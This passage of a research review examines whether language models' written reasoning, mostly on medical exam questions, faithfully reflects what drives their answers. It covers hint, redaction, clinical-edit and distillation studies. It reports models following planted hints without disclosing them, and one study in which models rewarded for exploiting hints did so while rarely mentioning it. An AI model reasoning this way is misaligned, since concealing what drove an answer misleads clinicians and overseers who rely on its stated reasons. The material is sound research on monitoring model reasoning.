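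On ARC-Challenge, the student already answered nearly every question correctly, so accuracy had little room to rise. The explanations were short and closely tied to the answer, which left little text for unrelated mistakes. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, accuracy hardly changed and the step error rate rose from 6.7% to 11.3%. The researchers do not count this as a replication, because the teacher's step error rate (8.8%) was higher than the student's before training.

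The researchers conclude from these cases that the risk arises when checking the answer leaves most of the explanation unchecked, the explanation depends on specialist knowledge, and the student is capable enough to imitate an expert. This fits the results, but one student and one science test are weak evidence for where the risk ends. ARC-Challenge differs from MedQA in its subject, its difficulty and the length of its explanations, and any of these could explain why the results differed.

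### The teacher's reasoning was still the soundest

The audit doesn't show that distillation checks fail, because it measured the student's reasoning and a distillation check is meant to grade the teacher's. DeepSeek's texts were the soundest of the three sets by both the judge's and the expert's labels, and the student's accuracy rose after training on them. A distillation check would therefore have correctly given those texts a good score.

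The researchers also trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on texts from a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B. Its majority-vote accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 84.4% for the copy trained on DeepSeek's texts, so a distillation check would rate DeepSeek's reasoning higher. That rating may well be right, but the researchers did not report an error rate for Qwen3-14B's own texts. The student trained on Qwen3-14B's texts had a step error rate of 41.1%, compared with 50.3% for DeepSeek's student. Anyone who used accuracy to choose which student's explanations to show patients would therefore have picked the one that made more false statements.

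The audit does weaken the argument that a student performs better because it has learned from valid knowledge and logic. In the audit, a student performed better even though the knowledge and logic shown in its text got worse. If accuracy can improve without the student learning to reason soundly, then unsound teaching texts might also improve it, as some of the incorrect traces did in the experiments by Bhambri and colleagues. Testing whether this happens in medicine would require the experiment with planted errors described in the previous section.

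### Reasoning that informs readers but teaches badly

A distillation check can also wrongly give good reasoning a low score. The clearest evidence comes from research on preventing distillation. Companies that sell access to a model may want customers to see its reasoning without letting competitors train on it, so researchers have looked for ways to rewrite reasoning that keep it useful to people but stop student models from learning from it.

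Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, removed remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait" from reasoning traces and moved each intermediate conclusion in front of the reasoning that supports it. In the invented case, "The clear X-ray makes pneumonia less likely" might come before the discussion of what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray. These changes leave almost all of the claims intact, so the text should be about as sound as before. Most of the 31 participants in a questionnaire judged the rewritten texts about as informative as the originals.

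All five students, which differed in size, did worse on every test, losing an average of 6 to 11 points across mathematics, programming and science. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, fell from 54.2% to 46.9% on a mathematics competition. Ding and colleagues explain that a person can easily read a conclusion before its justification, but a model that writes in this order has to produce the conclusion before working it out. This agrees with the result for shuffled rationales, where word order mattered only if the student had to write the rationale before answering.

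Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger effect in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. They instructed a model to rewrite solutions to school mathematics problems in dense technical language. The model also corrected some mistakes, so the share of solutions with the right answer rose from 88.8% to 91.6%. Yet a student trained on the rewritten solutions answered only 8.6% of test questions correctly, compared with 57.7% for one trained on the originals. A distillation check would have rated the more accurate set of solutions 49 points lower.

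It is less clear that these texts remained good for readers. A model judge rated their overall quality 3.83 out of 5, compared with 4.01 for the originals, but Ma and colleagues report no human ratings for this comparison. Their instruction also asked for text that a non-specialist would find obscure. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also found that this kind of rewriting can significantly reduce quality. The questionnaire by Ding and colleagues is better evidence that a text can keep its value to readers while losing some of its value to student models.

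Bhambri and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a reader study, without any attempt to sabotage the student. They trained models on several kinds of reasoning traces for the CoTemp QA questions and asked 100 people to rate examples, each person seeing only one kind. DeepSeek-R1's long, rambling traces produced the most accurate student in all but one case, but readers rated them the hardest to follow. Readers rated the short correct traces the clearest, but those produced the least accurate students.

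A low score can also reflect how the student was trained. Allouah and colleagues tested solutions from a teacher whose word choices had been steered to make the solutions hard to learn from. Some were readable, while others broke down into one repeated word. A student trained with equal weight on every solution reached 34% on school mathematics problems. Another reached 52% with a training method that estimated how much each solution would help and gave more weight to the useful ones. Students trained on ordinary solutions reached about 57%. The steered solutions therefore look about 23 or 5 points worse than ordinary ones, depending on the training method.

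The choice of test can reverse the result. *Beyond the Answer* trained a student model, Qwen3-8B, on MuSiQue questions, which require combining several facts from a set of documents. One copy learned from the answers alone, and another from the student's own reasoning on questions it had answered correctly.

| Training text | MuSiQue | 2Wiki (similar questions from another source) |
|---|---|---|
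| Answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% |
| The student's own reasoning | 42.6% | 52.1% |

The reasoning appears to hurt on new MuSiQue questions (−13.6 points) and help on 2Wiki (+4.2 points). All four students in the study showed the same reversal. The two sets did not cover exactly the same questions, so the reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Still, a student can do well on familiar questions by learning what their answers usually look like, which helps less on questions from elsewhere. The Med-CoReasoner experiment took its training and test questions from the same collection, MMedBench, so its scores don't show which set of reasoning would better prepare a student for other medical questions.

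## Testing whether the written steps drive a medical answer

Neither a physician's rating nor a student's exam score shows how a model arrived at its answer. Researchers have studied this in medicine by altering the question or the written reasoning in three ways and checking whether the answer changes. The table applies each alteration to the invented embolism case.

| Alteration | Example | What a faithful model should do |
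|---|---|---|
| Remove or corrupt a written step | In the model's own reasoning, change "the X-ray is clear" to "the X-ray shows a collapsed lung" and let the model continue | Answer pneumothorax, or openly correct the false step |
| Change a clinical fact in the question | Change the X-ray result in the question itself | Use the new result in the reasoning and answer pneumothorax |
| Add a hint | Add "the correct answer is heart attack" to the question | Ignore the hint, or state that the answer relies on it |

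How a model should respond to an altered case depends on what was changed. If a woman's age changes from 61 to 63, the answer should stay the same and the reasoning need not mention the change. Reasoning that states the model followed a hint is faithful, even if the answer could harm the patient.

### Hiding the facts that a model quotes

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, on the same 100 MedQA questions. In their first experiment, a causal ablation, each model gave up to five reasoning steps and then an answer. Every step had to include a short, exact quotation from the question. The researchers replaced one quotation at a time with "REDACTED" and asked the question again. They called a step causal if the answer changed.

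| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Accuracy with one quotation redacted | 90% | 78% | 84% |
| Steps whose redaction changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Redactions that made a right answer wrong | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Redactions that made a wrong answer right | 31% | 14% | 22% |

The researchers redacted text in the question, although the paper and Jiang and colleagues' review both describe this as removing reasoning steps. The model then wrote new reasoning from the remaining text, so the experiment can test whether the answer depends on a quoted fact but can't show whether it depends on the model having written the step.

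The redaction did not always remove the fact either. In the published example, a baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and large microbe-filled bubbles inside his white blood cells. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder. One redaction hid the words "recurrent bacterial infections" but left "due to his bacterial infections" in the next sentence, which explained why he had been in hospital several times.

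Even if a redaction removes a fact completely, an unchanged answer proves little when other facts support the same diagnosis. Suppose either the silver hair or the abnormal blood cells would be enough for the model to name the syndrome. Hiding only one changes nothing, because the other remains. By this test, neither step would count as causal, although the model used both and hiding both would change its answer. A good doctor would get the same result on this test. Afolabi and colleagues accept that redacting one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter, and they want future studies to remove several together.

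For all three models, removing steps turned more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct, which is why accuracy fell. The paper concludes that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, and considers this likely evidence of unfaithfulness. It bases this on the last two rows of the table, which are percentages of very different numbers of answers. ChatGPT-5 answered 92 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly. Removing steps made 5% of the 92 correct answers wrong, or about 4.6, and 31% of the 8 wrong answers correct, or about 2.5. The paper's text gives Claude's loss of accuracy as 1 point, but its table gives 8. The same calculation gives about 7.5 points, which supports the table.

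Some of the answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the redacted fact. A model run at its default settings can give different answers to the same question, especially one that is hard for it, and the experiment didn't repeat the original question as a control. So the finding that about 10% of redactions changed the answer is equally compatible with a model that doesn't use its stated reasons and with one that uses several reasons at once.

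### Adding a hint

In the hint experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning with the answer. When the hint was correct, accuracy rose to 99% or 100%. The table shows the results for incorrect hints.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
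| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Answers that followed the wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanations that acknowledged the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

This is much stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than the redaction results. Only the hint differed, the answers moved to the option it named, and most explanations gave only other reasons. Claude acknowledged 51 of the 100 wrong hints and none of the correct ones. It followed the wrong hints it acknowledged about as often as those it didn't (41 of 51 and 39 of 49).

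The acknowledgement rates are minimums, because a program searched for set phrases such as "the hint suggests" and could miss subtler mentions. The researchers also concede that models trained to follow instructions may understandably comply with an explicit hint. A hint presented as the correct answer looks like information from whoever set the question, and the prompt included no warning that it might be false.

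A further experiment used a less obvious cue. Before each question, the model saw three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B. When B was wrong in the test question, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time, and Afolabi and colleagues conclude that position had minimal influence. Gemini's results suggest a different effect. It answered 80% of the questions correctly when B was right and 97% when B was wrong, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. It may have learned to avoid B after seeing it three times in a row. If so, position did influence its answers, and none of its explanations mentioned position. (The paper's fourth experiment collected ratings from physicians and lay readers.)

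Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, ran a much larger test with 8,627 questions. They added one sentence that either asserted that a wrong option was correct or gave made-up clinical evidence for it. On a subset of 1,153 questions, a model judge checked whether the reply mentioned the added sentence. The judge agreed closely with a human annotator (kappa = 0.94).

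| | GPT-5.4 | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after an assertion | 49% | 62% | 73% |
| Chose it after made-up evidence | 21% | 43% | 63% |
| Reply mentioned the assertion | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| Reply mentioned the made-up evidence | 48% | 46% | 90% |

The bare assertion changed more answers than the evidence did, and fewer replies mentioned it. The model still adopted the wrong option in 61% to 88% of the replies that left out the assertion, so something outside the case may have influenced an answer even when the reply doesn't mention it.

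The two open-weight models mentioned the added sentence in 81% to 98% of their reasoning traces, far more often than in the replies. GPT-5.4's traces are not available. Afolabi and colleagues read only the short explanations in commercial models' replies, so the low acknowledgement rates they found may be weak evidence of what those models' raw reasoning contained.

The effect also depended on the apparent source of the suggestion. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 points more often when the assertion seemed to come from an authority, 53 points more often when it had no particular source, and only 4 points more often when it came from the patient. Results from a hint experiment that tests one kind of suggestion may therefore not apply to others.

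### Changing a clinical fact

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on questions from four medical sets, using 30 kinds of clinical edit, 17 to the model's reasoning and 13 to the question. One question was about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness that develops over years at high altitude, but the model again wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose acetazolamide.

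For each edited question, the main measure combines whether the new reasoning mentions the edit with whether the answer changes. A simple program looked for the new word in the reasoning or, when the edit reversed a statement, for any phrase such as "does not" or "denies". The table covers 10,615 responses from 11 models to edits of the patient's age or sex, the severity of a condition, or the presence of a finding.

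| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning registered the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not register the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues call the figure in the lower left cell the chain-decoupling rate:

decoupling rate = responses in which neither the reasoning nor the answer registers the edit / all responses to edited questions

The word search made many mistakes, mostly by counting unrelated phrases as matches. A model judge that looked for the meaning of the edit agreed much better with human labels. It gave almost the same rate (74.3%), so paraphrasing does not explain the result.

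The result is harder to interpret because most of the edits did not call for a different answer. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither clinician said that the correct answer had clearly changed. Acetazolamide, for example, is still the most reasonable of the four drug options for chronic mountain sickness. The clinicians agreed poorly on the details (kappa = 0.25). One called 38% of the cases ambiguous and the other 10%. In about a quarter of the sample, the edit added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the patient's coffee consumption, which could hardly have changed the answer.

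An unchanged answer was therefore usually acceptable, and the rate's validity depends mainly on whether the reasoning should have mentioned the edit. In the mountain sickness example it clearly should have, because the model described the wrong illness. But if an edit changes a patient's age from 45 to 75 and age has no bearing on the question, a doctor might not mention it either. The rate counts both cases as decoupling. The researchers recognise that a model might consider new evidence and correctly keep its answer without restating the evidence, but they had no examples of doctors' reasoning to show how often this would happen in good practice. The stricter clinician also considered 27% of the edited questions invalid and only 37% fully valid, and a model that ignores a nonsensical detail has not necessarily reasoned badly.

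The right-hand column of the table may be more informative. When an answer changed, the reasoning showed no sign of the edit in 16.6 of 19.5 cases, or 85%. The edit probably caused the change in those cases, but small models can also change their answers after trivial rewording, so some of these changes may have had little to do with the clinical content.

All the models behind the 72.9% are small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The highest and lowest rates come from weak models. BioMistral-7B had the highest, 96%, but its reasoning was only about 20 words long, which left little room to mention anything. Meditron-7B had the lowest, 26%, because its answers changed so often, and it answered only 24% of the original questions correctly. The distilled reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a rate of 51%.

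Xu and colleagues could not calculate the rate for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, because they had stored only the answers to the edited questions. These models changed their answers only 5% to 10% of the time after edits to clinical content. The researchers consider this consistent with decoupling, but a careful reasoner would also rarely change its answer when almost none of the edits change the correct one.

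A method by Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, avoids penalising a model for leaving out facts that did not matter. It first measures how much each fact influences the model's answers, by changing or removing the fact and asking the question many times. The size of the influence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers after and before the change:

influence = Σ p′ × ln(p′ / p)

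Here p is the probability of an answer option with the original question, p′ is its probability after the change, and the sum covers all the options. Suppose the model chooses embolism 90% of the time in the invented case and one other option 10% of the time. If removing the knee surgery changes both probabilities to 50%, the influence of the surgery is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. If changing the woman's age only lowers the probability of embolism from 90% to 89%, the influence of her age is about 0.0005.

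The method then counts how often the model's explanations cite each fact as a reason, and correlates those counts with the fact's influence on the answer. Explanations that usually cite the surgery and seldom the age would score highly. Matton and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old, and found medical explanations that were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer. The method needs many more responses per question than the decoupling rate does. It estimates which facts influenced the answer but doesn't show whether writing the explanation did.

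### "Decorative" and "unfaithful"

Xu and colleagues call reasoning decorative if it does not causally drive the choice of answer. Unfaithful reasoning must also misdescribe what did drive the choice. If a model chooses embolism because of the surgery and the breathlessness, and afterwards gives those as its reasons, the text is decorative but accurate. A reader could still use it to check the answer. If the model chooses heart attack because of a hint but writes only about the patient's symptoms, the text is unfaithful.

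The researchers say that their tests can show only that reasoning is decorative, not that it misleads anyone. This is more cautious than other parts of the paper, which present the decoupling rate as the primary measure of faithfulness. The rate alone does not fully establish even that the reasoning is decorative, because it is measured by changing the question, and testing whether the written reasoning drives the answer requires changing the reasoning itself.

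### Changing the model's own text

Xu and colleagues also altered the models' written reasoning by cutting it short, deleting a step, changing a number, inserting an irrelevant note or swapping two steps. They removed the original answer and had the model continue from the altered text. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero, and for 11 of them accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points.

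But accuracy can stay the same while many answers change, if about as many become right as become wrong. The paper's appendix gives the share of answers that changed.

| Model | Reasoning cut short | One step deleted | Irrelevant note inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 16% |
| Med42-8B | 23% | 12% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | 5% | 1% |

Adding an irrelevant note, such as a remark that the question uses standard notation, shows how easily an answer changes for no good reason. For Llama, deleting a step had no more effect than adding such a note. For Qwen2.5-14B, cutting the reasoning short changed 17% of answers, while adding a note changed only 1%, so the written reasoning did have some influence. Most answers still stayed the same, perhaps because the model still had the question and could work out the rest again. None of these edits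 inserted a false clinical statement, which would be the most direct test of whether clinical reasoning drives the answer.

In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested two small models that answer questions about X-rays and scans. They changed one clinical detail in the model's own reasoning, such as whether the heart is enlarged, so that the text implied a different answer. When they placed the altered text where the model's own reasoning would go, LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer in 74% of cases and MedGemma-4B did so in 62%. Rewording the text without changing its meaning changed the answer in at most about 3% of cases.

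When the altered text was instead presented as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed it only 33% of the time and MedGemma 56%. The same model can therefore seem to ignore its reasoning or rely on it, depending on how the experimenter presents the change. The reasoning in this study was very short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma, and most questions needed only a yes or no. If the last sentence before the answer says that the heart is not enlarged, answering "no" takes very little reasoning. Changes that swapped left and right had much less effect, and the answer followed them in only 17% and 47% of cases.

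Thapa, Wu and colleagues made a cruder change in *Reasoning or Knowledge* (EACL 2026). They started the model's response with a statement such as "Hmm, I think the answer is…", followed by a wrong answer and a remark that the model was unsure and should think more, then let the model continue. The table gives accuracy across 11 sets of biomedical questions.

| Model | Normal | With a misleading opening |
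|---|---|---|
| MedReason-8B | 50.4% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.4% | 29.3% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 52.9% | 45.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.7% | 68.0% |
| o4-mini | 74.4% | 74.3% |

MedReason-8B, a small medical model that the team had retrained, lost more than half of its accuracy. In 86% of its failures, it copied the wrong answer from the opening. The much stronger o4-mini lost no accuracy. The team also added similar false starts, followed by correct reasoning, to a quarter of a Llama model's training examples, which cut its relative loss of accuracy from 19% to 5%.

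This appears to contradict the audit by Xu and colleagues, in which altering the reasoning had almost no effect on accuracy. Differences between models can't be the whole explanation, because both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points in the audit and by 15 points in the other study, after a misleading opening. The question sets overlapped only partly, but the alterations also changed the reasoning in different ways, which matters more.

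Deleting a step removes information that the model can recover from the question. In the invented case, the question still mentions the knee surgery after the sentence about it is deleted from the reasoning. A misleading opening adds a statement that the question does not contain, and it names an answer option. A model may therefore reach the same answer to most questions without its written reasoning and still follow a false statement placed there. These results are compatible because deletion tests whether the text is necessary, while inserting a wrong answer tests whether text can be enough to change the outcome. The misleading opening is also close to a hint, so it is clearer evidence that a model can copy an answer from its own text than that clinical steps lead to a conclusion.

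Linzmayer and Elhadad selected 40 reasoning traces in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had adopted a wrong answer without mentioning a misleading sentence in the question. They cut each trace at several points, attached the first part to the same question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times, so any shift towards the wrong answer had to come from the trace. The wrong answer typically reached a probability of one half about a third of the way through the trace when the misleading sentence had contained made-up evidence, and almost three quarters of the way through when it had been a bare assertion.

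In these cases the written reasoning affected the final answer by passing on the influence of a misleading sentence it never mentioned. The researchers chose traces in which that sentence had a clear effect, so the result does not show how common this is. They did not compare these traces with ordinary ones, in which the probability of the final answer may also rise late.

### Whether writing out the reasoning improves accuracy

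Another test compares a model's answers with and without written reasoning. If accuracy rises or falls, that suggests writing the reasoning changes the answer, though the different prompt can also affect the model in other ways.

Xu and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by a median of 0.4 percentage points across nine open-weight models, which they count as further evidence that the reasoning is decorative. But Llama-3.1-8B lost 12 points, which is better evidence that its reasoning harmed its answers than that it had no effect. Thapa and colleagues, however, found that step-by-step prompting raised the same model's accuracy from 44.4% to 51.6%. They used different prompts and more question sets, so neither result is a fixed property of the model.

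In the largest study of the question, *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks using clinical records and other real clinical text in nine languages. The tasks included extracting facts from notes, assigning codes and answering questions. Each model did every task twice, once giving only the answer and once reasoning step by step first. With step-by-step reasoning, 82 models (86%) scored lower. Stronger models lost less, with Gemini 2.5 Flash falling by 1.6 points, DeepSeek-R1 by 2.1 and GPT-4o by 3.5. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than one point.

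The loss was greater when the reasoning was longer. Longer reasoning often goes with harder cases, so Wu and colleagues compared both prompts on the same cases, and the pattern remained. The loss was smaller when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the patient's text, which suggests that some of the loss comes from reasoning that departs from the record.

Unlike exam questions, many of these tasks require finding a fact and returning it in an exact format. Extended reasoning may add little to such tasks, and a long response has more chances to break the format. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 also write reasoning by default, so for them the comparison is probably between two amounts of reasoning.

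*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) gives an example of how reasoning can spoil a correct answer. A model correctly chose colchicine when asked only to name the drug that treats acute gout. Asked to reason first, it wrote that colchicine works for acute attacks and that allopurinol is for long-term prevention. It then discussed side effects, which were not part of the question, and chose allopurinol. The extra text changed the answer, but the new answer contradicts what the model had written about the two drugs. A reader who checked only whether each statement in the reasoning was true would have missed the problem.

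Results for newer models are mixed and depend on the task. In *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026), turning on reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score for writing clinical notes from 0.515 to 0.454, and the score fell on all three sources of consultations. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, found that OpenAI's two gpt-oss models did better with reasoning set to high than to medium. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 audit 148 patient records at three levels of reasoning effort. The model wrote 72% more text at the highest level than at the lowest, but its accuracy varied by only 0.7 percentage points, or one case. The benchmark's developers think the difficulty was in finding the relevant records and telling similar verdicts apart, and that longer reasoning did little to help with either.

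## What faithfulness tests can and cannot show

The hint experiments on medical questions follow a design that Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. In their prompts, the correct option in every example was in the same position, such as B. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

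*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) describes tests that alter the model's reasoning instead of the question. One test cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and asks the model for its answer. If the answer has stopped changing by the second sentence, the rest of the reasoning is probably post hoc, meaning that the model wrote it after the conclusion was settled. Lanham and colleagues warn that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that, in the model family they tested, a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its reasoning more than smaller and larger ones did. A larger model can answer more questions without writing out its reasoning, so a low score on this test may partly reflect ability.

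In 2025, a team at Anthropic applied hint injection to models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to general multiple-choice questions and examined the answers that the hints changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. When the team trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint, the models learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*.

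### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in prompts without hints. The study used 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and collected ten answers to each question. Answering yes to both, or no to both, is a contradiction.

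In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no because the two are in different hemispheres. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no again, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts.

The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. The 0.04% is compatible with the 25% acknowledgement rate from Anthropic's study, which covers only answers that a hint had changed. The 0.04% covers all pairs, including the many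 that the model answered consistently.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls. They treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The check is easy to adapt to medicine because it needs no access to the model's internals. A clinician could ask whether embolism is more likely than a heart attack in the invented case and then, in a new conversation, ask whether a heart attack is more likely than embolism.

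### Twelve models, five hints and two ways of counting

*Lie to Me* tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on 498 questions from MMLU (a broad exam collection that includes medicine) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Each question appeared once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. The table covers the 10,276 switches that followed five of the hints. It excludes the sixth, which reordered the options and so left no words to search for.

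| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

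As judged by Sonnet, the 12 models' rates ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Model size explained little of this variation, and two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56% and 81%. The newest model came out in early 2026, so the rates do not cover today's leading models.

The models acknowledged suggestions from a person, or supposedly from their own past, less often than hints that involved cheating. This is a concern in medicine, where suggestions usually come from a referring doctor, an earlier note or the patient. Acknowledgment can also depend on whether the hint is helpful. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. On medical questions, Claude Opus 4.1 similarly acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones.

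A keyword search found the hint acknowledged in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final replies. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, which left little reason to discuss anything else in the reply. Either way, someone who sees only the reply misses most of the acknowledgements.

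The two columns in the table come from the same texts. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three ways of detecting an acknowledgement:

- A search for set phrases found one in 74.4% of cases.
- The same search, with a panel of three model judges for the texts it missed, found one in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, found one in 69.7%.

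For the professor hint, the panel method and Sonnet agreed barely more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.06). In 883 cases only the panel method detected an acknowledgement, and in 2 cases only Sonnet did. In a typical disputed text, the model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement because it mentions the professor. Sonnet does not count it, because the model presents its conclusion as independent.

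Young considers both readings defensible. But all of these models had given a different answer without the hint, so a claim of independent analysis is probably misleading even if the model mentions the professor. The phrase search measures whether a reader would learn that there was a hint, while Sonnet's verdict is closer to measuring whether they would learn that the hint affected the answer. There were no human labels to check either method against.

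The choice of method also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 by the panel method and seventh by Sonnet, which weakens the statement in *Lie to Me* that the rankings are stable. Published acknowledgement rates for DeepSeek-R1 include 39% from Anthropic's team, 59% from Chua and Evans, and 75%, 92% and 95% from Young's three methods. Some of this spread comes from differences in hint wording and model version, but Young applied all three methods to the same texts.

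### The case that written reasoning is not an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning alone is not enough to explain a model's answer. They set out four criteria for a faithful explanation:

- **Causal relevance.** Changing a stated step should be able to change the answer.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer should result from the stated steps and not from something else that the steps rationalise.
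- **Completeness.** The text should disclose every factor that was critical to the answer.
- **Soundness.** The steps should follow the standards of correct reasoning.

Barez and colleagues say the fourth criterion is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, but they also call the four criteria jointly necessary. Keeping soundness separate from faithfulness avoids this conflict.

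They then collect cases in which a model's reasoning fails the criteria. When a hint changes the answer but the reasoning does not mention it, the reasoning violates completeness and often causal dependence. In one example of silent error correction, a model miscalculates one side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment, so the stated steps do not lead to the stated answer. Models also take shortcuts they do not report. When researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that one pathway estimated the sum while others did exact calculations. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the one.

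Barez and colleagues think such mismatches arise partly from how language models work. A model processes many things in parallel, and several pathways may lead to the same answer, but text can describe only one thing at a time. Removing a step may have no effect because another pathway still produces the answer. They concede that most of the evidence for this comes from small models.

Their medical examples are illustrations, not experiments. In one, a model reads a chest CT scan, predicts lung cancer and adds a step-by-step rationale based on clinical guidelines. Its developers present the rationale as making the prediction transparent. In another, a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and justifies it with textbook knowledge. The justification may help a doctor check the diagnosis, but it could also encourage too much trust and hide a systematic error.

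To see how common such claims are, the team had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chain-of-thought reasoning. In 21.7% of them, a central claim depended on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. Among the medical papers, which the team also checked by hand, the share was 40% (14 of 35). With so few medical papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 56%, so medicine may be only slightly worse than average.

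Barez and colleagues consider whether faithfulness is too strict a standard, since people also give tidied-up accounts of their own thinking. They answer that human experts in critical fields can be cross-examined against documents and other evidence, that training can push a model to hide its objectives, and that researchers can inspect a model's internals in a way they cannot inspect a person's. They still recommend using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but testing it before anyone relies on it as an explanation.

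### Hints that work through the written steps

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests treat an incomplete account as a false one. They ran a standard hint test on three small models and found that, for at least 80% of the answers the hint influenced, the reasoning did not mention it. They then examined that reasoning using other methods.

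One method replaces the reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so some of the supposedly unfaithful texts did affect the answer. But in most settings, most answers stayed the same. A different method retrains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time. By this test, at least half of the texts from Llama-3.2-3B contained a step that affected the answer. This standard is generous, because one such step is enough and a longer text has more chances to contain one. The two methods also gave conflicting results about which models were faithful.

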